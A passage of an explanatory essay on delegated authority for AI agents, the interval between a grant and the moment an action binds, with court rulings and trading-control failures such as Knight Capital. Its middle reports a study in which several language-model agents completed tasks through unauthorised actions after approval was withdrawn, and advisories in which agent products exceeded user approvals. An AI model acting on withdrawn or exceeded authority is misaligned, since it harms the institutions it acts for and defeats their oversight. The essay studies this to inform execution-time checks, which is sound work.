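# Authorisation and binding effect in delegated AI decisions: the interval between them in regulated settings

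## What separates a grant of authority from a binding action

Delegated AI decision-making means letting an AI system make decisions or carry out actions that a person or institution would otherwise handle. It could be used for customer refunds, stock exchange orders, benefit claims and parts of medical care. The institution gives its permission before the action takes effect, and in between, the facts, the rules or the permission itself may change.

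Suppose a retailer lets an AI agent (software that uses an AI model to choose and carry out steps towards a goal) issue refunds of up to £100 without asking anyone, starting at 09:00. At 11:50 the agent prepares a refund of £60. At noon the finance manager withdraws the permission. The payment system reaches the refund in its queue at 12:10 and sends the money. The retailer has paid out under a permission it ended ten minutes earlier, even though nobody broke in and no component malfunctioned.

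The retailer is the *principal*, the person or institution that holds a power to act and lets another exercise it. The power to decide on the retailer's behalf whether a customer gets money back is a *decision right*. The permission given at 09:00 is the *grant*, the act by which a principal gives an agent authority, with its scope, conditions and end. Until 12:10 the £60 refund is a *proposal*, a specific action that the agent has chosen but that has not yet taken effect. The *binding moment* is when the action takes legal, financial or operational effect. *Finality* comes later, when the retailer can no longer undo the payment through the ordinary process.

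| Time | Event | Term |
|---|---|---|
| 09:00 | The retailer permits refunds of up to £100 | Grant |
| 11:50 | The agent prepares a refund of £60 | Proposal |
| 12:00 | The finance manager withdraws the permission | Revocation |
| 12:10 | The payment system sends the money | Binding moment |
| 17:00 | The retailer's chance to recall the payment ends | Finality |

The *interval* runs from 09:00 to 12:10. The agent's authority was *stale* for the last ten minutes, meaning the grant was valid when the retailer made it but not when the action took effect.

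Engineers have their own names for the binding moment. Santos-Grueiro (2026), in *Temporary Authority, Permanent Effects*, uses "commit boundary" for the last point at which a system can withhold an effect. *From Intent to Execution Grant* (2026) uses the term "execution boundary" and separates a general permission from the release of one concrete action at that boundary. A lawyer might pick another point. If the retailer had emailed the customer at 11:52 to confirm the refund, that promise might have bound the retailer before any money moved.

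The case also leaves open whether the manager meant to stop only new refunds or those in the queue as well. In *Governance of Delegated Authority Problem Space Report*, Bucci and Lu want institutions to decide beforehand whether actions already under way may finish. They think some race between withdrawal and action is unavoidable. Their report is one of several drafts from the Decentralized Identity Foundation, a membership body that develops digital identity specifications.

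### Capability and authority

The finance manager's withdrawal changed what the agent was permitted to do, but at 12:10 the agent could still pay the refund as easily as at 11:50. Bucci and Lu distinguish the ability to perform a task from the legitimate right to act, and add that no automated system generates its own authority. Authority always comes from a principal who holds the right or has received it from someone else. Rules, professional norms and personal accountability keep ability and right separate among people. In software only explicit controls do this, and where they are missing a system acts to the limit of its ability.

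Buiting (2026), in *Governing Delegated Authority in Agentic AI*, a master's thesis at Groningen, adds *autonomy*, the degree to which a system selects and executes its means without step-by-step direction. A system can be highly capable and autonomous and still have no permission to act. Buiting's interviews at the IT services company CGI suggest how institutions lose sight of this. Staff there often settled questions of authority through design choices and local judgement, without any explicit decision. If a developer connects the refund agent to the loyalty-points system, for example, the agent can give away points, but perhaps nobody has decided that it should be allowed to. The interviews cover only one company, so they are weak evidence of how common this is.

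On Bucci and Lu's account, an operation exercises authority if it commits resources or changes the state of its surroundings, and advice does not. This test works well for the refund but less well where staff routinely approve a system's recommendations. Bucci and Lu themselves describe arrangements in which software filters and routes cases, shaping the outcome without formally deciding it. The test helps to locate when a decision becomes binding, but it is a poor guide to who really made the decision.

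### Four steps in a decision

Economists have divided the same ground more finely. Fama and Jensen (1983), in *Separation of Ownership and Control*, set out to explain why organisations survive when the people who make the decisions do not bear most of the gains and losses. They split a decision into four steps:

- initiation, which produces proposals for using resources and structuring contracts;
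- ratification, the choice of which proposals to carry out;
- implementation, the execution of ratified decisions;
- monitoring, which measures how the decision-makers performed and applies rewards.

Fama and Jensen group initiation and implementation as *decision management* because the same people usually do both. They call ratification and monitoring together *decision control*. Managers with little of their own at stake are more likely to stray from the interests of those who carry the risk, which is why other people should have control. In a small firm run by its owner, one person can efficiently do all four steps.

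Fama and Jensen were writing about people in private organisations, so applying their argument to software is an inference. An AI agent bears none of the gains or losses, which removes their main reason for letting one party hold every step. Initiation and implementation are the natural steps to give the agent because it has the case file, and Fama and Jensen would place those steps with whoever has the detailed knowledge. Software can also collect the figures for monitoring, but somebody at the retailer still has to judge the results, and it is not obvious that rewards would influence an agent.

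At 09:00 the retailer ratified, in bulk, every refund under £100 that the agent might later propose, so nobody at the retailer looked at the £60 refund itself. Ratification therefore came before initiation, the reverse of the order in Fama and Jensen's list, so a grant can become outdated before its first use. Having a manager approve each refund in turn would restore the order and shorten the exposure, but would still leave a gap between approval and payment.

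### The claim that authority fails at the moment of action

The Foundation's drafts build a general position on this gap. Bucci, Caballero and Karp, in *Threat Model for Delegated Authority in AI-Mediated Systems*, hold that delegated authority fails when someone acts on it, rather than when someone issues it. They start from four axioms:

1. Authentication is necessary for authority but does not suffice. Proof of who is acting leaves open whether that party should still be acting, and for whom.
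2. "Authorization without enforcement is advisory." A permission that nothing tests at the moment of action amounts to a recommendation.
3. Evaluation must happen at execution, because the conditions that made a delegation valid may have lapsed by the time the delegate uses it.
4. Authority depends on the current state of the principal, the delegate, the scope and the conditions of the grant.

On the third axiom, the payment system should have tested at 12:10 whether the permission of 09:00 still stood.

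These are editor's drafts, not adopted standards, so an institution can use the axioms to support an argument but cannot cite them as a rule. The threat model lists no ratified version, and the companion reports are labelled "Pre-Draft". In August 2026, the task force was still moving from rough to first drafts of its chapters on existing protocols, according to the Decentralized Identity Foundation's *DIF Newsletter #64* (2026).

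The central claim goes too far as an account of causes. Bucci and colleagues themselves call excessive permission at issuance the most common failure to bound authority, and a principal makes that mistake before the agent does anything. Santos-Grueiro's evidence also suggests that time is not the only cause. It consists of 17 security advisories for three agent products (Cursor, OpenClaw and Claude Code), all describing faults that the vendors have since fixed. In each, the product went beyond what somebody had approved. Five involved an approval that stayed in force after something changed, such as a rewritten script or a tightened policy. Security engineers call this a time-of-check to time-of-use fault. The other twelve faults required no such change. In one, a user approved an exact command and the product ran the same program with different arguments.

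The seventeen advisories were selected by fixed rules from three products, so they can't be used to estimate failure rates in banks or hospitals. But in all seventeen, a check at execution that compared the approval with the actual effect could have caught the fault. The Foundation's position is much stronger as advice about where to put the check than as a theory of what goes wrong.

### Why regulation raises the stakes

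A regulated institution has less freedom than a retailer to write off even a small sum such as £60, because its duties tend to fall on particular people at particular moments. Someone must answer for an order when it goes to the exchange, or for a drug when a nurse gives it. Bucci, Caballero and colleagues observe in *Delegated Authority Problem Space Report* that an agent, as software that may exist for only seconds, can never be the responsible party. The principal also keeps some responsibility after delegating. Mateescu, in *Legitimate Delegation and the Preservation of Human Agency in Trustworthy Agentic AI*, describes delegation as redistributing responsibility without removing it. If a grant ends at noon and the action binds at 12:10, the institution has to establish who held the duty at 12:10, and the manager who signed the grant may have changed jobs since.

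Outsiders also rely on the result. The other party to a trade can't see the grant of authority behind it, and may have resold the shares by the time anyone notices that the authority had ended. A pharmacist who dispenses against an electronic order is in a similar position.

The date of a decision also matters to the people it affects, because the time limit for challenging it commonly runs from the decision or from notice of it. If an agency cannot say whether it decided to stop a benefit when the software computed the result, when an officer signed it off or when the payment failed to arrive, the claimant cannot tell how many days remain to appeal. This uncertainty makes the right to contest the decision much less useful, and Mateescu counts contestability among the conditions of legitimate delegation.

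### Whether the interval is anything new

A sceptic can fairly reply that delegation has always had this interval. A bank pays a standing order every month on an instruction the customer may have given ten years ago. An attorney sells a house under a power of attorney that the owner signed before falling ill. Durable powers of attorney exist because people lose capacity after signing. Bucci and colleagues concede in the threat model that the failures they list "are not new", and they treat powers of attorney and guardianship as society's existing response to a principal who can no longer direct a delegate.

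The sceptic is right about the interval itself, but an AI agent can combine an attorney's discretion with the speed of a payment system, which neither precedent does. Machines execute standing orders in great numbers, but the customer fixes the payee, amount and date in advance. An attorney has discretion but is one person working at a human pace.

The discretion matters because the agent chooses its steps after the grant. Conventional software spells out how to do a task, but an agent that runs on a language model works this out as it goes. Bucci, Caballero and colleagues argue that no one can therefore list beforehand the permissions it will need. Their example is an agent that pays household bills the day before they fall due. It needs the power to move money, which would also let it put the money into a risky venture.

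Working faster leaves more actions in the queue when permission ends. Suppose every refund waits twenty minutes for payment and the permission ends at noon. A clerk who prepares six refunds an hour will have two waiting at noon, while an agent that prepares one a second will have 1,200.

Bucci and colleagues write that a person who loses authority partway through a task stops, while an autonomous agent with no route for escalation does not. Santos-Grueiro tested a similar case with five models on 18 tasks, using local test services and a prompt that allowed a change only while the approval and its conditions still held. Partway through, Santos-Grueiro withdrew the approval or altered a fact on which it depended. The agent received no signal in one condition, a factual notice in another, and a tool for looking up the current status in a third. The table below counts the runs in which the agent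 completed the task through an unauthorised action, out of 36 unless another total is given. The counts for Claude Fable 5 exclude runs that the provider's filter refused.

| Model | No signal | Notice | Status tool |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 26 | 15 | 26 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 34 | 10 | 32 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 25 | 1 | 2 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 17 of 22 | 0 of 23 | 17 of 27 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 30 | 0 | 22 |

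GPT, Fable and Sonnet nearly always stopped once a notice arrived, so it is too simple to say that people stop and agents carry on. Some of the weaker results also reflect timing. In 12 of its 15 failures under notice, Qwen had sent the final instruction together with the preparatory one, before any notice could reach it.

The agents were much worse at finding out for themselves. Only GPT regularly used the status tool after the change, in 34 of 36 runs. When the ordinary reading tools would have revealed the change, every model still went ahead more than half the time. The study had no human comparison, and a clerk who hadn't been told would also have let the kettle refund go through. But a clerk may overhear the finance manager or read the noon email, while an agent gets only the signals that someone has arranged to send it or that it happens to look up.

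A notice to stop an action can be sent promptly and still go to the wrong system. By noon the refund agent had finished handling the kettle complaint, and the £60 refund was in the payment system's queue. A message to the agent would have prevented the next refund but not this one, which had already passed to the payment system.

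## How to find the moment an action binds

To stop the £60 refund at noon, the finance manager needed to know beforehand that refunds take effect in the payment system. An institution can work this out for each type of action before it grants any authority:

1. List every effect of the action on the institution, on the person concerned and on anyone else likely to rely on it.
2. Mark each effect as legal (a right or duty begins, changes or ends), financial (money or another asset moves) or operational (a person or a system starts to do something different).
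3. Find what produces each effect, which may be a rule of law, a term of a contract or an event in a system. Note the date of any rule, because courts and legislatures change them.
4. Find the last point at which somebody can undo the effect, and establish whether that person has the right to undo it as well as the means.

This is a working method, not a legal test. Step 3 often needs a lawyer, because a rule may apply to something the institution regards as a mere calculation or a routine letter.

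Suppose the retailer did email the customer at 11:52 to confirm the refund, and that the local law treats such an email as a binding promise. The list would then look like this:

| Time | Effect | Kind | Produced by | Last point to undo it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 11:52 | The retailer owes the customer £60 | Legal | The email, under the law of contract | Just before the email goes out |
| 11:53 | The warehouse writes off the returned kettle | Operational | The agent's update to the order record | When the warehouse scraps the kettle |
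| 12:10 | £60 leaves the retailer's account | Financial | The payment system's queue | 17:00, when the chance to recall it ends |

A manager who blocked the payment at 12:05 would have kept the money in the account, but the retailer would still have owed it. The list also changes how the agent's conduct should be judged. Its permission still stood at 11:52, so it created the debt with full authority, and the payment at 12:10 only settled that debt. Whether authority was stale therefore depends on the effect in question. The safest deadline for checking authority is the earliest effect that the institution cannot undo by itself.

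Legal, financial and operational effects can come in any order, and courts have sometimes found that the legal effect arose at a moment the institution did not expect. Three rulings show this, though none involved an AI agent. The software produced statistical credit scores in one case, filled in a letter template in another and traded by fixed rules in the third, so any lesson for agents is an inference.

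### A credit score that was already the decision

SCHUFA is a private German company that estimates how likely people are to repay loans and sends these scores to lenders. A lender refused a loan to a woman, called OQ in the court papers, after SCHUFA sent it negative information about her. She asked SCHUFA to give her the data it held on her and to delete entries she thought were wrong. SCHUFA told her the score and outlined its method, but withheld the factors and their weights as a trade secret. It added that the lenders made the decisions on contracts.

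The judges in the Court of Justice of the European Union's *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023) disagreed. They were interpreting Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation, the EU's main data protection law, for the first time, according to Verfassungsblog's *To Score Is to Decide* (2023). The article gives people the right not to be subject to certain automated decisions. It applies on three conditions:

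- there is a decision;
- the decision rests solely on automated processing, which includes profiling;
- the decision has legal effects for the person or affects him or her in a similarly significant way.

The judges read "decision" broadly enough to include the calculation of a score. Nobody disputed that SCHUFA's scoring was profiling. On the last condition, they relied on the referring German court's finding that a bank almost always refuses the loan when the score is too low. They held that when a score plays such a determining role, calculating it is itself the decision. In law, the decision was therefore made before the bank had done anything with the application.

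Their main argument was that treating the score as only a preparatory step could leave OQ without an explanation. A person subject to an automated decision can ask for meaningful information about the logic behind it. SCHUFA would not have to give OQ this information, because it would have decided nothing. The bank might have to, but could not, because it did not know how SCHUFA had reached the score.

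EU law therefore prohibits a scoring company from making a decision of this kind unless it is necessary for a contract with the person, legislation authorises it with suitable safeguards, or the person explicitly consents. Even then, the person can at least ask for human intervention, give their view and contest the result. The judges left the German court to decide whether Germany's provision on scoring supplied the necessary authorisation, which that court seriously doubted.

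The difficulty with this test is that the status of a score depends on what somebody else does with it. Suppose an agency sends the same score to two lenders. One refuses nearly everyone below a fixed threshold, and the other treats the score as a minor factor among many. On the reasoning of the Court of Justice of the European Union, the score is an automated decision for the first lender and probably not for the second, although the same software produced it at the same instant. The judges did not say how much reliance is enough. Nor did they have to examine how bank staff handled the scores, because the German court's question already assumed that lenders drew on them strongly. An institution that wants to know where it stands has to measure how often its staff depart from the software's output. (What counts as meaningful human involvement is a separate problem.)

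The ruling also identifies which step counts as the decision only for the purposes of data protection, and does not address when a loan contract comes into being. Still, its reasoning applies beyond credit. DataGuidance's *Hamburg* reports that, on the day of the judgment, Hamburg's data protection commissioner drew a comparison between credit agencies and AI systems that prepare decisions. If an AI agent ranks job applicants and the recruiter nearly always follows the ranking, the ranking could be the decision.

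### A letter with no decision behind it

In November 2014 Joseph Pintarich owed the Australian Taxation Office about $1.16 million, of which roughly $335,000 was interest for late payment. His accountant asked the office to remit (cancel) the interest. An officer in Hobart discussed the debt with Pintarich by telephone, and Pintarich asked for the outcome in writing so that he could take it to his bank. The officer entered some details into a template for bulk letters and did not read the letter before it went out.

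In the letter, dated 8 December 2014, the office agreed to accept a lump sum of $839,115.43 by 30 January 2015 and described this "payout figure" as including interest. The sum was only slightly more than the tax itself. Pintarich borrowed the money and paid on time. Three weeks later the officer told the accountant that he was still considering the request about interest. The effects arrived in this order:

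| Date | Event | Kind of effect |
|---|---|---|
| 8 December 2014 | The office sends the letter | Operational |
| December 2014 or January 2015 | The bank lends on the strength of the letter | Financial |
| 30 January 2015 | Pintarich pays the lump sum | Financial |
| 15 May 2015 | The office refuses full remission and demands $344,604.90 | Legal |
| 13 May 2016 | The office remits part of the interest | Legal |

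Pintarich challenged the May 2016 decision, arguing that the office had already used its power to remit the interest in December 2014 and could not use it again. He lost by two judges to one in the Federal Court of Australia (*Pintarich v Deputy Commissioner of Taxation*, 2018). All three judges agreed that the letter naturally read as saying that the lump sum would clear the whole debt. But the majority, Justices Moshinsky and Derrington, held that a decision required both a mental process of reaching a conclusion and an outward expression of that conclusion. Because the officer had reached no conclusion about the interest, the letter was not a decision to remit it.

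The officer had unlimited power to remit interest, but he believed that an internal policy capped him at $75,000 and gave this as his reason for not deciding. Although a valid grant of authority was in force and a letter had gone out in the Deputy Commissioner's name, there was still no decision on the interest.

AUSPUBLAW's *Automated Processes and Administrative Law* (2018) explains that the majority took its two elements from an earlier judgment by Justice Finn. That case, Semunigus, helps locate the binding moment because it concerned the outward act. A member of a refugee tribunal signed a decision on 12 June 1998 and handed it to the registry. Later that day the applicant's adviser sent in further arguments. The registry sealed copies on 16 June and wrote to the applicant on 18 June. Finn held that the arguments came too late, because a decision is final once an act has left the decision-maker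 unable to reopen it at will. On appeal three judges accepted his definition but differed over how it applied to those dates. As Finn applied it, a decision can bind days before the person affected hears of it.

Justice Kerr, dissenting in Pintarich, thought the majority had turned a description of how people usually decide into a requirement. He would have considered whether the officer's conduct fell within the agency's normal practice and whether the world at large would understand the outward act as a decision. He found for Pintarich on both points. He argued that nobody could safely rely on official correspondence if an agency could disown a letter by pointing to its officer's private thoughts. The bank had relied on this letter when it lent money and might not have lent it otherwise.

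Kerr also objected that the majority's test was becoming outdated, since Australian departments already used automated systems to make decisions in bulk. The majority accepted that its result might seem unfair and create uncertainty, but expected such cases to be rare. Kerr doubted this, and he seems right. Under a strict mental-process test, fewer of an agency's outcomes count as decisions when it removes its officers from the process, and the recipient of a letter cannot tell whether an officer reached the conclusion it states. The test would also apply to refusals, so an application refused without an officer reaching a conclusion would still be open.

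Legislation can remove the difficulty. Kerr cited section 66 of Australia's Business Names Registration Act 2011, which allows computer programs to make decisions that stand as the agency's own. Step 3 of the procedure should therefore include checking the statute that confers the power for such a provision.

The majority left open whether the letter could bind the tax office on other grounds. Pintarich also wanted to argue that it formed a contract, or that the office could not go back on a statement he had relied on. The Federal Court of Australia refused to hear these arguments because he had not raised them at trial, where the office might have called different evidence. The majority also described Finn's definition as a general statement that might not fit every issue.

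### Trades that nobody knew about

Quoine ran a cryptocurrency exchange, and B2C2 traded on it through software that ran with almost no human involvement. On 13 April 2017 Quoine changed some passwords but forgot to make a related change to the program that placed most of the exchange's standing orders. The program could no longer get outside prices and stopped placing new orders to exchange ether for bitcoin. By 19 April few orders were left. The exchange's system then calculated that two customers could no longer cover their loans of ether, and automatically bought ether for them at the best price available.

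The best price available was B2C2's. Maxime Boonen, the director who designed its software, had set a fallback price of 10 bitcoin for one ether for when market data ran out. Thirteen trades went through at about 250 times the market rate. Quoine's exchange settled them at once and credited B2C2 with about 3,092 bitcoin. Quoine noticed the next day, cancelled the trades and reversed the entries, although its terms described a filled order as irreversible.

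B2C2 sued, and in *Quoine Pte Ltd v B2C2 Ltd* (2020) a majority of the Singapore Court of Appeal held Quoine liable for breach of contract. The majority was four of the five judges, according to Fountain Court Chambers' *Major judgment in cryptocurrency case handed down by Singapore Court of Appeal* (2020). Each contract formed when one program accepted the other's offer. Neither side knew of the trade or its price at that moment, but the judges did not think this mattered, because both sides had chosen to trade this way.

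The legal and financial effects therefore occurred almost together on 19 April. A day later Quoine reversed the financial effect, but the legal effect remained. Step 4 therefore separates the means of undoing an effect from the right to undo it. B2C2 did not get its bitcoin back. The price had risen so much by the time of the trial that ordering Quoine to perform the trades would have caused it substantial hardship, so the judge declined to do so and left damages for a later hearing.

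Quoine's main defence was mistake. Its two customers had believed they were buying near the market price, and a contract can fail if one party is mistaken about its terms and the other knows it. Singapore law may also grant relief if the other party only ought to have known, provided that party behaved unconscionably. Programs acted on both sides, so the court had to decide whose knowledge counted. Quoine proposed imagining the parties face to face on a trading floor just before the deal. The judges found this artificial and looked instead at the programmer's knowledge, because B2C2's software was *deterministic*, meaning it always produced the same output from the same input and could do only what Boonen had programmed.

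In *Quoine v B2C2*, the Singapore Court of Appeal examined what Boonen knew from when he wrote the trading program until the contracts formed. WongPartnership's *Singapore Court of Appeal clarifies application of unilateral mistake in algorithmic trading* points out that the trial judge had considered only the time of writing. The longer period covers someone who writes an innocent program, later learns that others are trading by mistake, and lets it run in order to profit. On the morning of 20 April, Boonen emailed Quoine about a major breakdown, and Quoine presented this as proof that he knew of a mistake. The email fell outside the period because he sent it after the trades.

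Quoine could not succeed unless Boonen knew, or ought to have known, that only a mistaken trader would ever accept his fallback price, and meant to take advantage of the mistake. The trial judge had found that Boonen chose the price mainly to keep the program running and to protect B2C2 if something unexpected happened, thought trades at that price unlikely, and did not consider in detail how they might come about. The appeal judges saw no reason to disturb these findings.

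This reasoning about knowledge has less weight than its fame suggests. The Singapore Court of Appeal had already rejected the common law defence because the customers were mistaken about how the exchange would function, not about a term of their contracts. It left open whether the other ground of relief, which requires unconscionable behaviour, could cover such a mistake, and examined Boonen's knowledge on the assumption that it could. The programmer's knowledge also doesn't affect when a contract binds, only whether a party can escape it afterwards.

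The judges confined their approach to deterministic programs. *Non-Deterministic Artificial Intelligence Systems and the Future of the Law* considers the systems this excludes, whose output can vary even when the input does not. The developer of an agent that runs on a language model may not know what price it will offer next month, so their knowledge when building it reveals little. Knowledge from later in the period would probably matter more. The judges referred to the knowledge of the person running the algorithm as well as the programmer's, and that person may receive an alert at 11:00 and leave the agent trading until noon.

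### One output under different tests

The rulings come from three legal systems and three branches of law, so no single court would apply them all. They date from 2018, 2020 and 2023, and anyone relying on one should first check for later rulings and amendments. Even so, applying them to the same facts shows how much the result depends on the choice of test.

Suppose a borrower owes £10,000 to a publicly owned lender. On Friday the lender stops accepting settlements below £9,000, but nobody updates its software. At 10:00 on Monday the software scores the borrower's ability to repay, and at 10:05 it emails an offer to accept £7,000 in full settlement. No officer sees the score or the email. On Tuesday a budgeting app with fixed rules accepts the offer for the borrower and pays.

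| Test | Result | Moment |
|---|---|---|
| Reliance in practice | An automated decision, if the lender's offers nearly always follow the score | Monday 10:00, when the software calculates the score |
| Mental process | No decision to give up £3,000 | None |
| Outward act, as Kerr proposed | A decision to give up £3,000 | Monday 10:05, when the email goes out |
| Contract, subject to the programmer's knowledge | A binding settlement, unless the app's programmer set out to exploit lenders' mistakes | Tuesday, when the app accepts |

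A plea of mistake by the lender would probably fail, because its software was following its settings when it offered £7,000, much as the programs in Singapore arrived at their prices by running as designed. The lender's better argument would be that no officer decided to give up the £3,000.

The tests give different results because they settle different disputes. The reliance-in-practice test lets borrowers seek an explanation at the point where it is most useful, when the score shapes the outcome. The mental-process test protects a public body from commitments that nobody there meant to make, but disadvantages people who trusted its letters. The Singapore approach holds traders to the method of dealing they chose, except where someone exploits a known error.

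A lender in this position cannot pick the test it prefers, because the borrower may bring any claim local law allows. It would do better to record all three moments and prepare for each. It needs a lawful basis for automated scoring before 10:00 on Monday, and must confirm before 10:05 that the £7,000 offer is still approved. By Tuesday it can no longer count on withdrawing the offer.

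## Automated trading, from approved strategy to settled trade

A share order passes through more systems than the £7,000 loan settlement did, and several of them can bind somebody. Suppose a pension fund's investment committee approves a trading strategy in June. In October the fund's software, following the strategy, sends a broker an order to buy 50,000 shares at no more than $20 each. Traders call this the *parent order*. An order of that size could push up the price, so the broker's algorithm splits it into a hundred *child orders* of 500 shares and sends them to an exchange throughout the day.

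Each child order goes through automatic checks before it reaches the exchange. *Execution* happens when the exchange matches it with a seller's order. A clearing house then becomes the counterparty to both buyer and seller, and at *settlement* the shares and the cash change hands.

| Stage | Who authorises it | What becomes binding | Who can undo it, and by when |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strategy | The fund's investment committee | Nothing outside the fund | The committee, at any time, for future orders |
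| Parent order | The fund's software, under the strategy | The broker's duty to carry out the order | The fund, for any shares not yet bought |
| Child order | The broker's algorithm, under the parent order | Nothing while it stays with the broker | The broker, until it leaves |
| Pre-trade check | The broker, through limits set in advance | An order on the exchange that a seller can accept | The broker, until the exchange matches it |
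| Execution | The exchange's matching system, under its rules | A contract at the matched price | Neither party alone |
| Error review | Exchange officials | Their ruling that the trade stands or falls | US: a party must generally ask within 30 minutes of execution. EU: each exchange has its own procedure |
| Clearing | The clearing house, under its rules | Each side's obligation to the clearing house | The clearing house, where its rules allow |
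| Settlement | The securities depository, on the parties' instructions | The transfer of shares and cash | Nobody, by the ordinary route. US: one business day after the trade. EU: two business days |

The interval here is four months, and the fund becomes bound up to a hundred times, once for each child order that is matched with a seller. If the committee withdraws the strategy at 11:00, when forty child orders have executed, the fund owns 20,000 shares. It can avoid buying the other 30,000 only if somebody cancels the parent order and the broker cancels any child orders already waiting on the exchange.

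The US moved to settlement after one business day in May 2024, and the EU is due to follow on 11 October 2027. Settlement is rarely the deadline that matters, though. The US procedure for "clearly erroneous" trades covers prices far from the market, so it doesn't help a buyer who ordered ten times too many shares at a normal price. The trade stands, and the buyer can only sell the surplus and bear any loss. Cancelling the trade without a right to do so would invite a claim for breach of contract, as happened to Quoine.

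### The last check before the exchange

The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates US securities markets, adopted Rule 15c3-5, the market access rule, in November 2010. It applies to brokers that can trade directly on an exchange, for themselves or for customers. Until then, some brokers had offered "naked" access, in which customers sent unfiltered orders straight to the exchange under the broker's identifier. The broker was legally responsible for those trades but might know nothing about them.

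The SEC's *Risk Management Controls for Brokers or Dealers With Market Access* (2010) concluded that controls applied only after the trade were inadequate. High-speed algorithms could already place more than 1,000 orders a second. The SEC calculated that if a faulty algorithm sent orders averaging 300 shares at $20, and staff took two minutes to notice, it could enter 120,000 orders worth $720 million.

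A broker's controls must be reasonably designed to stop:

- orders that exceed a credit limit for the customer or a capital limit for the broker itself;
- orders that look like mistakes because of their price or size, or because they duplicate others;
- orders that break a rule applying before entry, or that involve securities the customer or broker may not trade;
- use of the trading systems by people without authorisation.

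Surveillance staff must also receive reports of executed trades immediately. In the SEC's *Responses to Frequently Asked Questions Concerning Risk Management Controls* (2014), its staff explain that the checks must be automatic if the execution involves any electronic system. A floor broker who takes an order by telephone, writes it on a paper ticket and trades it in person may check the order by hand. These answers are the staff's views and do not bind the SEC.

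The broker must keep the controls under its direct and exclusive control, except that it may assign some regulatory checks to a customer that is itself a broker. The broker can buy the software from an independent supplier, but only the broker can change a customer's credit limit during the day. This arrangement follows Fama and Jensen's division of a decision. The customer proposes the orders, and the broker, whose own money is at risk, decides which ones go ahead.

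The EU's counterpart is Commission Delegated Regulation 2017/589, usually called RTS 6 (regulatory technical standard 6), which has applied since January 2018. Article 15 requires firms that trade by algorithm to limit the price, value and volume of each order and the number of messages they send to an exchange. It also requires a counter that switches off a strategy after a set number of repeated executions until a designated staff member switches it back on. In exceptional circumstances, a firm can send an order for a specific trade that the controls have blocked, but only if the risk function verifies it and a designated person authorises it. Article 12 adds a "kill" function, which lets the firm cancel all its unexecuted orders at once. Legislators can amend both sets of rules, so a firm should work from the current consolidated text.

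These checks belong at the very end because any system that handles an order after a check can alter or multiply it, and because a check on total exposure needs to include the orders the firm sent a moment ago. A morning check on a parent order would miss any later alteration or duplication, as well as the exposure from orders sent since.

But most of these controls check the order and do little to check the authority behind it. Suppose the pension fund's committee withdraws its strategy at 11:00 and nobody tells the broker. A child order at noon for 500 shares at $19.80 would still go through, because it is within the credit limit, sensibly priced and of ordinary size. RTS 6 comes closer to checking authority by requiring a firm to block a trader's orders for an instrument if it learns that the trader has no permission to trade it, but somebody still has to update the list of permissions.

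### Knight Capital and the orders that were already full

Knight Capital accounted for about a tenth of trading in US-listed shares in 2011 and 2012. Its router, SMARS, split parent orders into child orders by fixed rules and used no AI agent. The SEC's *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013), a settled order whose findings Knight neither admitted nor denied, traces the router's failure on 1 August 2012 back nine years.

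In 2003 Knight stopped using a function called Power Peg but left the code on its servers. Power Peg relied on a counter that added up the shares traded and stopped the child orders once the parent order was filled. In 2005 Knight moved the counter to an earlier point in the program and did not retest Power Peg. After that, if anyone had switched Power Peg on, the router would have kept sending child orders even after the parent order was filled.

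In July 2012 Knight installed new code for a New York Stock Exchange programme for retail investors, due to start on 1 August. The new code reused the flag that had once activated Power Peg. A technician failed to copy the code to one of the eight servers. Nobody noticed, and Knight had no written procedure requiring a second technician to check.

From about 8:01 on the morning of the launch, an internal system sent staff 97 emails that mentioned SMARS and the error "Power Peg disabled". Knight had not designed these messages as alerts, and nobody acted on them before the market opened at 9:30. Seven servers then handled the new orders correctly, but the eighth ran Power Peg and kept sending child orders regardless of how many shares Knight had already traded.

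While processing 212 small parent orders, the router obtained more than 4 million executions in about 45 minutes, for over 397 million shares in 154 stocks. Knight was left with about $3.5 billion of unwanted shares in 80 stocks and had sold about $3.15 billion of shares it did not own in the other 74. It eventually lost more than $460 million on these positions. The trading also affected other investors. In 37 stocks, the price moved by more than 10 per cent while Knight accounted for over half the trading.

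Each customer's order authorised Knight to trade up to a set number of shares, and that authority ended when Knight reached the number. The child orders sent after that were unauthorised. Another part of Knight's system had recorded that the parent orders were filled, but Knight had not set it up to pass that information to the router.

Most of Knight's checks were at earlier points, where customers' orders came in. It had no adequate check on what left the router, such as a comparison with the orders that had gone in. One control limited prices to within 9.5 per cent of the best available quote, but it did not apply to these orders because Knight had received them before the market opened. The unmatched trades accumulated in an account with a $2 million limit, but Knight had not linked that limit to any control that could stop orders. Senior staff could see the account growing on a monitoring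 screen, but the screen did not display the limits, sent no automatic alerts and ran late when trading was heavy.

Knight also had no procedure for deciding when to disconnect a faulty system. Staff searched for the fault while the router kept trading. In one attempt to fix it, they removed the new code from the seven servers that were working correctly, which activated Power Peg on those as well.

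The customers' grants were sound. Both the check and the stop failed, and the missing check caused more of the damage. The router averaged nearly 1,500 executions a second, so even a perfect stop after one minute would have left almost 90,000 unwanted trades. As the SEC points out, a simple second look at the installation could have prevented the episode, but a check on the router's output would have worked against faults nobody had foreseen.

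Knight also had an earlier warning about stale data. In October 2011 it ran a disaster recovery test over a weekend, and one desk kept using the test data to quote prices after the market opened on Monday. Knight lost nearly $7.5 million. It then added a check of the test data to a checklist and restricted the system involved, but did not consider whether its other systems might also send orders based on stale data.

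Knight paid $12 million to settle the case, which the SEC (2013) described as its first enforcement action under the market access rule. The rule required Knight's chief executive to certify each year that the controls complied with it. The certificate signed in March 2012 stated only that Knight had "processes" to comply, and the chief executive had not noticed the difference.

### Citigroup's $444 billion basket

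A person made the original error at Citigroup, and an algorithm then sold the shares on a fixed schedule. On 2 May 2022, a UK bank holiday, a trader in London wanted to sell $58 million of European shares to offset part of a client's trade. The Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), which regulates conduct in UK markets, fined the firm two years later and described the events in its *Final Notice* (2024).

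The trader meant to enter 58 million dollars but typed the number into the field for units of a share index, creating a basket of 349 share orders worth $444 billion. Another field should have revealed the mistake by showing the basket's value, but its price feed was down and the system used a price of −1 per unit instead. The field therefore showed −58,000,000, the figure the trader expected.

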